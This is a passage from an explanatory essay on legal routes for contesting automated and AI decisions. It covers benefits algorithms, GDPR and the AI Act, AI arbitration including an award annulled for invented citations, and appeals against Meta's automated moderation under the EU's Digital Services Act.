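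A case about schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, deals with secrecy more directly. The school district scored teachers with software from the company SAS. The software used students' earlier test results to predict how they would do, then credited or blamed their teacher if they did better or worse. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score. The scores also depended on one another. The district said correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

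In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores that a company's system gave them. He did not think the constitution entitled them to the company's secrets. If the company kept its secrets, the solution could be for the district to stop dismissing teachers over scores that nobody could check. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scoring system was irrational, since the constitution lets governments use fairly crude methods. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

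The Houston ruling is a weaker precedent than the Idaho one because the Houston judge decided only that the claim could go to trial, while the Idaho judge examined the quality of the tool. Together the cases suggest that a government can use a formula to make serious decisions if people can check it and it has some sound basis in data. Both rulings came from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

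People also have to know that there is a formula to challenge. The National Health Law Program's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, by lawyers who represent people on Medicaid, says that recipients often don't understand that an automated system made the decision, or how it did so. The lawyers argue that this lack of understanding may violate the Constitution.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

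Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

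When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 of the GDPR lets the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Governments will more often rely on a law that authorises the automation. Article 22 requires such a law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but does not spell out the same three rights. How well a benefit claimant can contest an automated decision may therefore depend on what the national parliament wrote.

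The word "solely" could have let agencies avoid the ban simply by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's highest court made this harder in the SCHUFA case, when it treated a credit score as a decision in its own right because lenders relied so heavily on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank making the decision might not know how the score worked, and the credit agency that did know could say it had decided nothing. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores benefit claimants for fraud risk, if officials nearly always act on the score.

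In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had made automated decisions when it closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that these reviews had any real influence, and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the decisions. Although Uber is a private company, a public agency that claims human review could face the same demand for evidence of what its reviewers did.

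In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court then considered what makes an explanation useful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but the credit company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

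This is close to the worksheet that Ledgerwood needed. It would let someone notice that a credit company had recorded a debt they had already repaid. It is less useful for finding a fault in the formula itself. An expert may need the complicated version for that, but the court considered that version inadequate for the customer, so an agency should ideally provide both.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of many AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including some that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. But it doesn't entitle the person to a new decision. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written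 by people, so it might not cover a tool like the one in Arkansas, whereas Article 22 can apply to any kind of software.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the EU's institutions reached a deal to change the timetable and the obligations for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 relies on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, it is unclear how much people can use it in practice before the main high-risk rules apply.

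### Changes under way

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the aim as moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

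National governments seem to have resisted this. An early draft from the Council, where they negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the changes. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes on AI training, cookies and sensitive data, but mentions none to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the two could negotiate, so the present Article 22 remains in force.

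Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which would normally include decisions about home care. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which gives the government some control over a safeguard that applies to its own agencies.

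In the United States, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The governor signed the new one on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must explain in plain language what the system did and how to ask for corrections and a human review.

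The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, look at the relevant primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". A hearing officer who could see only a budget figure, as in Idaho, would not meet these requirements.

The law is weaker on who can use the right. An organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can demand correction of wrong facts, but not of scores or predictions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people can't sue under it if an organisation ignores them. The law also exempts most decisions by bodies covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA treats Medicaid as a health plan, so a cut like Ledgerwood's would probably fall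 outside Colorado's law, even though the law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. The law applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state agency.

How strictly Colorado will enforce the law is uncertain too. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. In October the state published draft rules, and the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months before the rules apply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked the state to strengthen the rules.

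California's new rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn them. This is a firmer guarantee of review than Colorado's, but the rules cover only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and do not apply to public benefits.

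Australia has chosen to require disclosure. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must say in its privacy policy if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an official sign the result. Carney points out that the organisation must disclose that it uses automation, but probably not how the automation works. Under this rule, a person with a Robodebt letter would have learned that a computer was involved, which was widely known by 2018, but not that the department had averaged their income. The government has also kept the rule that exempts cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, so it could still hide important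 details of a future scheme in those documents.

### A right to contest, or a right to a human?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have a legal right to challenge significant decisions made by AI. They say American AI policy has focused on audits and other checks of whole systems and neglected the individual. A challenge can correct errors that an audit would miss, because the person affected often has information that the system lacks. It also respects people's dignity by letting them respond before someone else settles a matter that affects their life.

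Kaminski and Urban point out that such rights already exist outside government. An American who sees a charge they don't recognise on a credit card bill can dispute it, and federal law specifies how the bank must respond and by when. The procedures they compare differ in whether they set out detailed steps or only a general standard, and in whether they include a rule about who should win. A right that lacks both clear steps and a rule about the result is easy to grant and may be worth very little. Colorado's seems closer to this kind, since it describes the reviewer carefully but gives no standard for deciding when the original decision was wrong.

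In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers whether people should be entitled to have a human decide instead of a machine, and finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing. Humans also make mistakes, have prejudices and give reasons that don't match how they decided. If a machine is more accurate, insisting on a human could leave people worse off. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one based on predictions that match what happens. For example, of the people given a 30% chance of missing a loan repayment, about 30% should miss one.

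The two positions are more compatible than they look. Someone can contest a decision without claiming that a human should have made it, and an agency can both offer appeals and test its software. They differ mainly in where protection should come from. Kaminski and Urban rely partly on the affected person to find the error, whereas Huq's approach would require the government to make the system reliable for everyone, including people who never complain.

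Robodebt is good evidence for Huq's argument. A right to contest did little for most people because only about one false debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. If the department had compared a sample of averaged incomes with people's real payslips before sending any letters, it would have found the problem at once. A duty to do this might have protected hundreds of thousands of people. But someone would have had to enforce that duty against a department that wanted the savings. The scheme ended because individuals took their cases to court.

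Calibration describes how a system performs across a group, so even a very well-calibrated system can be badly wrong about one person whose unusual circumstances it doesn't record. Measuring calibration also requires a true answer to compare with the output. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but nobody can later observe how many hours of help Ledgerwood should have had. That depends partly on how much independence the state thinks a disabled man should have, and he has a strong claim to be heard on that question by someone who can change the number of hours.

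## On what grounds can an AI determination be set aside?

A reviewer with the power to change a result still needs a legally accepted reason, called a ground. Grounds range from the widest, that the result is wrong, to the narrowest, that the person or system that made the decision had no authority to make it. Each ground also has a standard of review. For example, an appeal court might correct any error of law but change a finding of fact only if the error is obvious and affected the result.

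Suppose a state pays a travel allowance to people who score at least 12 points for difficulty getting about. A program gives Ana 6 points and refuses her claim. Her doctor wrote that she can walk 200 metres, but a clerk typed 2,000, which lowered her score by 4 points. The scoring rule also counts only how far a person can walk on most days. Ana's illness leaves her unable to stand on one or two days a week, without warning, so she can't rely on walking to work. A rule that took this into account would give her another 4 points. Correcting the typing error brings her only to 10, so she also needs someone to change the rule or make an exception to it.

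### From a wrong result to a wrong decision-maker

A tribunal that decides the merits afresh gives Ana her best chance, but only if it can depart from the scoring rule. Australian tribunals look for the "correct or preferable" decision. If the rule is in the agency's own guidance, a tribunal can prefer a different result and grant the allowance. If the rule is in legislation, only one score is correct, and the tribunal must give Ana 10. A government can therefore weaken merits review by moving a formula from guidance into legislation.

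Courts are more cautious about wrong facts. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the English Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if nobody can seriously dispute the true fact, the claimant did not cause the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. The typing error in Ana's case easily meets the first two conditions. On the third, the agency would argue that the error made no difference because it would have refused her at 10 points anyway. She would have a harder case if an assessor had watched her walk and estimated 2,000 metres, since courts usually leave such estimates to the assessor.

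An argument about the law, the kind that ended Robodebt, could help Ana more. If the statute grants the allowance to people who cannot "reliably" walk a certain distance, the programmers misread it when they counted only what a person can do on most days. If the statute is clear but a minister's regulation narrows it, the regulation may be invalid. Either way, the agency would have to score Ana again under a different rule, and with the right distance she would get 14 points. It would also have to change the program for everyone else.

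If the rule is lawful, Ana could argue that it is unreasonable. The classic English test is whether the decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and American federal courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". She would probably lose under either test, because counting most days, though crude, is quick and treats people alike. The Houston teachers lost a similar argument about their scores. Some legal systems use a more demanding test, proportionality, in which a court asks whether a less harmful measure would have achieved the same purpose and whether the harm to the person is out of proportion to the benefit. Ana could argue that one more question on the form would have identified people like her with very little extra effort.

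She might also win on procedure, if the agency never showed her the figure of 2,000 metres. The agency would then have to hear her fairly and decide again. It would correct the distance, give her 10 points and still refuse her.

Finally, Ana could argue that the statute gave the decision to an official and nobody authorised a program to make it. Australia's social security law rules this out by treating the program's decisions as the secretary's own. Elsewhere the argument may succeed, but the official who then remakes the decision will probably apply the same rule. The argument can also hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man had relied on a tax office letter, produced with a computer template, that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Australia's Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision, because no official had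 made up their mind to waive the interest.

So Ana can win on the facts, the procedure or the lack of authority and still not get the allowance. She needs a tribunal that can depart from the rule, or a court that finds the rule unlawful or disproportionate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, Dutch courts thought they could not consider proportionality in childcare benefit cases. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance, and parents paid the rest. If the authority later decided that a parent had not paid their full share, or could not prove it, it often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered €8,000. A mother who could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share, but not the remaining €500, would have to repay all €8,000.

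Software influenced which parents this happened to. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to select applications for officials to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. But the model did not calculate the debts, so even an unbiased one would have sent parents into a process that could ruin them over a few hundred euros.

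Many parents appealed. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that a parent who had not paid the full cost was not entitled to any allowance, and that the authority had to recover the whole allowance. Dutch administrative law generally prohibits decisions whose harm is disproportionate to their purpose, but the court thought it could not apply that rule because the benefits legislation left the authority no choice.

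On 23 October 2019 the Council of State dropped its earlier strict reading of the legislation. It held that the authority could set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and could consider the parent's circumstances before recovering money. In the example, the mother could prove €9,500 of costs. An allowance of 80% of that is €7,600, so she would repay €400 instead of €8,000.

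The 2019 rulings suggest that the law had never required such harsh results. There was still a case for the strict reading, because Parliament had written a tough law to prevent fraud, and a court that softens every harsh rule takes over the legislature's work. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals, and the government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, the Council of State accepted in its own review that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Until it changed course, parents could have a hearing before independent judges and still lose, because the judges checked whether the authority had applied the rule, not whether the result was fair.

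### Arbitration: binding awards and few grounds

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. They usually get a faster decision than a court would give them, and in return they give up most of their right to appeal. The arbitrator's decision is called an award. As NCLC, an American consumer law centre, notes, the winner cannot enforce an award until a court confirms it, but the court does not rehear the case. Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), passed in 1925, a court can vacate an award, meaning set it aside, in four situations:

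- a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or "undue means"
- an arbitrator was evidently biased or corrupt
- the arbitrators wrongly refused to postpone the hearing or to hear important evidence, or misbehaved in some other way that harmed a party's rights
- they exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they did not produce a final and definite award

None of these grounds covers an award that is merely wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) that an arbitrator who even arguably interpreted the parties' contract has not exceeded his powers, however bad the interpretation. The federal appeals court that covers California will also vacate an award that is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law", but few awards meet either standard. Section 11 lets a court correct an obvious miscalculation. If an arbitrator had decided Ana's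 claim after misreading her doctor's letter, she almost certainly could not get the award set aside.

The US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot widen a court's review by writing extra grounds into their contract. They can instead agree to pay for a private appeal before other arbitrators, which some arbitration organisations offer. English law allows wider review, since a party can appeal to a court on a point of law unless the contract excludes this. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, most international commercial contracts that choose arbitration in London do exclude it.

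### The AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. It handles two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

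Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant agrees to use the AI system and pays $2,500, and the other party then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract requires it. By accepting, both sides agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision" and that a human arbitrator will review, revise "as needed", validate and finalise it. The Association's earlier rules did not include the words about revising.

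Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and comment. This helps the parties catch wrong inputs before anyone decides the case. For example, a builder can point out that the AI has recorded a delay of 60 days instead of 6.

The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement. The AI then writes an analysis of the main issues, which the arbitrator can edit or comment on, and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve the draft, change it or rewrite it before signing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the AI's issue analyses or its draft, only the signed award. They then have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation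 errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider anything else.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may not have decided a real dispute yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association's June description of the process, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, doesn't mention a completed case. The association advertises savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* attributes these figures to trials of the system. Akin Gump also reports a projected 30–45 days to an award, down from 60–75. If both sides used every deadline in the rules, their filings alone would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, so the projection seems to depend on parties filing early.

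The association insists that only the human decides, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule about a preliminary decision by the AI. Whether the human actually decides could matter under section 10. The parties consented to a human review of the AI's draft, so an arbitrator who signed without reading it would arguably exceed the powers they gave him. But the losing party would struggle to prove this, because it has not seen the draft and can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it. It has also agreed not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. It can request copies of the case documents, except any that the association considers privileged or confidential.

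### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec: an award with invented citations

In 2021 Osman, a care provider in Montreal, asked a public health authority for back pay, and the authority refused. Their contract gave Osman 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent the notice nearly three years later, claiming about C$1.2 million. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. ARIHQ and Osman asked a court to annul his award.

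Quebec courts can annul an arbitration award only on a short, closed list of grounds, much like section 10. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan said he could not consider whether the award was correct, or even reasonable. The providers argued that the 90-day deadline broke a public policy rule against private limitation periods. He rejected that argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment. He added that Quebec's appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

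Their other argument succeeded. Jeanniot had supported his reasoning with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, and the judge found that none of them existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The judge inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check its output.

The parties had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten people, so they were entitled to a decision from him. The judge also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. He accepted that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly, or on a less important issue. But these citations were the only legal authorities behind the reasoning, and a proper look at the case law might have changed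 the result. On 22 April 2026 the judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had reached his own view and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked them. If this is true, the tool supplied part of the justification but not the decision, so it is hard to argue that he delegated his authority. The invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but they reveal little about who decided the case. The judge argued more convincingly that an arbitrator who had searched for real authorities might have found some that contradicted his view.

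The new arbitrator could still dismiss the claim, given what the appeal court had said about notice requirements. The Quebec Superior Court acknowledged that in an ordinary appeal or judicial review, a correct or reasonable decision might stand despite a procedural fault like this one. In arbitration, by contrast, it can be easier to overturn a decision for how the arbitrator wrote it than for being wrong. An arbitrator who badly misread the law but cited real cases would probably have kept his award.

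Courts in other countries might have ruled differently. In England, the providers would have had to show that the fault caused "substantial injustice", so a court could have upheld the award if real citations would have led to the same outcome. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and Mayer Brown thinks a court there could annul an award that an AI had in fact decided. In the United States, law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to set aside an award under the FAA. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warned that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

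All of these approaches depend on someone noticing the problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no hallucinations. As the tools get better at citing real cases, hallucinated citations will become rarer as evidence of overreliance, even if arbitrators delegate more.

### LaPaglia v. Valve: a challenge that never reached the merits

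John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Valve's platform Steam, claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had cost him $3,266.72 in higher prices. Steam's terms sent the dispute to arbitration, and in January 2025 the arbitrator rejected his claim along with those of 22 other people. LaPaglia asked a federal court to vacate the award, arguing that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced his role to AI.

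LaPaglia had little evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the petition pointed to claims in the award that nobody had made in the arbitration, including one about the game platform Roblox. It also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments. LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT whether the prose looked AI-generated, and it said yes. A chatbot's answer to that question is very weak evidence, and human arbitrators also make factual mistakes and hurry before holidays. Valve said there was no evidence that the arbitrator had used AI to decide or draft the award.

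In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether an arbitrator's use of AI is grounds for vacating an award. The Federal Arbitration Act sets out when a court may vacate an award but does not by itself let a federal court hear the request. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or more than $75,000 at stake. His antitrust claims were federal, but they belonged to the finished arbitration and not to the petition, and the award he wanted to overturn was for zero dollars. A Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June. Someone with a small claim may therefore have to challenge an arbitrator's use of AI in state court.

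### Who can reasonably accept a final answer?

Narrow grounds can suit people who choose them. Suppose a contractor and a supplier have a $40,000 dispute every year or so, and the arbitrator gets one in ten wrong, favouring each side equally often. On average, each company gains as much from these mistakes as it loses. If an appeal costs each side $5,000, both would be better off agreeing in advance to accept the occasional wrong award.

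This works only if the mistakes fall evenly on both sides. Different human arbitrators have different biases, which partly cancel out over many cases. A single AI system used in every case could favour the same kind of party each time, perhaps the one that keeps better paperwork. Companies that use the AI arbitrator regularly should therefore care more about its average results than about their right to challenge a single award, and they can stop using it if the results look skewed.

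Ana is in a different position. A wrong refusal costs her the allowance, and a wrong payment to someone else would not make up for that. She can't take her claim to another welfare agency. The state wrote the rule, runs the program and saves money when it refuses her, so it has a weak case for asking her to accept a quick answer for the sake of efficiency.

LaPaglia's case falls somewhere in between. He agreed to arbitration, but only by accepting terms that Valve had written. A long appeal over $3,266.72 would make little sense, yet a legal error in Valve's favour could affect many customers with similar claims. Bloomberg Government reported that the AAA expects to extend its AI arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes. Under the present rules, a party can still refuse the AI after a dispute has begun. That protection would matter much more to an employee than to a construction company,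 because an employer could otherwise make every new recruit sign a contract consenting to the AI.

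## How do appeals against automated content moderation work?

People who join Facebook or Instagram accept terms that let Meta, which owns both, remove posts and close accounts. Meta often uses software to do this. A user in the European Union who objects has up to three options: complain to Meta, go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body certified under EU law, or ask the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up, to hear the case.

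A Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes used the second route after Facebook removed a picture. It showed a naked person with both nipples blurred, which Meta's rules allow. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, the photographer brought the dispute to the centre, a settlement body, in December 2025. The centre disagreed with Meta, which restored the photo in March 2026, a better result than most of the centre's users can expect.

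### The platform's own review

Software can remove a post in two main ways. A classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule, and the platform removes it if the estimate is high enough. A matching system compares the post with a bank of images the platform has already judged to break its rules, and removes any copies. A classifier might mistake a blurred nipple for a visible one, while a matching system might remove a harmless photo because someone wrongly added it to the bank.

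Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform that finds it was wrong must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give the user reasons and tell them where else they can seek redress. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

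It is unclear whether this requires a person to read every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording allows staff to supervise the process at a high level. The phrase "under the supervision of" supports this reading, since lawmakers who wanted a person to decide each complaint could have written "by". But if a model rejects the photographer's complaint and nobody looks at it, that decision does seem to rest solely on automated means, even if an engineer checks the model's average accuracy every week.

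The stricter reading would be more expensive. If a platform received 100,000 complaints a day and a person needed three minutes for each, it would need 625 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Under the looser reading, staff could review only some of the complaints, but the platform would have to select them carefully. If the model passed on only low-confidence cases, staff would never see the mistakes it made with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of rejected complaints would catch some of those mistakes and show how common they were.

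The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to the Council of the European Union's text. The audit covers their duties under Article 20, so an auditor could ask for evidence of what the staff actually did, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

### AI review at Meta in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. It said it would introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta's goal was to automate 90% or more in some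 categories by the end of the year.

Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Some Meta employees worry that the company is moving too quickly and supervising the models too little. Both could be right, because the comparison doesn't show how many errors remain. If human reviewers wrongly decided 10% of cases, a model with 13% fewer errors would still get 8.7% wrong, or 87,000 in every million. The comparison also depends on who judged which decisions were wrong, and on whether wrongly removing a post counted the same as wrongly leaving one up.

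It is harder to tell how much of the appeal process Meta has automated. In its March announcement, Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans, but that need not mean a person reads every appeal. 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report, says that human reviewers usually handle appeals. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta planned to give AI more power over appeals too, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

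Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March, saying they had broken its fraud rules. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." That may have been true of Meta's own process, but Article 21 of the DSA gives people in the EU the right to go to an outside body, and Article 20 requires the platform to tell them so. Meta told The New York Times that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised, which is a fair defence of the new models but doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

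Even a good appeal can be too slow. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not get back in for several more hours. A review that took one day would have come too late to help. Meta blamed its automated systems, but its explanation changed the next day.

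Meta can provide much faster human review for a few important accounts. In October, Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat the two presidential candidates equally or be fined about $98,000 a day. Wallace reports that Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever software restricted a campaign's advertising account. Doing the same for every user would cost far more, and most users don't have a court acting on their behalf.

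### Out-of-court dispute settlement

The Czech photographer could next turn to Article 21. In Prighter's copy of the text, the article lets users choose any certified body that covers their type of dispute, without first complaining to the platform. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years. The body must be independent of both platforms and users and know the subject, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. It must be free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays all of the body's fees when the user wins.

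Platforms must engage with the body "in good faith", but it cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform that loses can still leave the post down. Either side can also go to court.

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff first check whether a dispute falls within its remit, which excludes issues such as copyright and hacked accounts. They then ask the platform for the disputed content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. They don't judge whether the rules are good. In the photographer's case, the blurring met Meta's rule on nudity, so the centre recommended restoring the photo but showing it only to adults.

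From April 2025 to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made some 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. When it had the content to review, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But the results varied a lot with what the user wanted:

| What the user wanted | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
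|---|---|---|
| Removal of someone else's post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Return of their own post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Return of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% therefore comes mostly from posts that platforms had left up, many of them reported as hate speech. It would be a poor guide to someone's chances of recovering an account. It also isn't the platforms' error rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute.

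### Why a default win may restore nothing

In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never reviewed the content, because the platform didn't send it. If the content has not arrived after 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour, which it did 7,378 times. When a dispute is about a post still online, staff can sometimes follow the user's link and review it anyway, but they can't do that for a deleted photo or a closed account.

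If the Hansons had gone to the centre and Meta had sent nothing, they would probably have received a decision in their favour, but their accounts could still have stayed closed. Meta wouldn't have had to comply, and the decision would have given it little reason to reconsider, since nobody outside the company would have examined whether the couple had committed fraud. The centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

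The problem is worst for account bans. People sent the centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans, and Meta provided the content for fewer than 100 of them. For a ban, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the user's profile bio instead, which is of little use. Some platforms claim that bans for repeatedly sharing forbidden content fall outside Article 21, but the centre says this is wrong.

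Some of these failures could be technical. YouTube began sending content only after it and the centre had finalised a data-sharing agreement. But a platform also has something to gain by withholding a post. It loses automatically on procedural grounds, but avoids the risk that an independent reviewer will find it misapplied its own rules. It presumably still has to pay the fee, but may prefer that to a finding on the merits.

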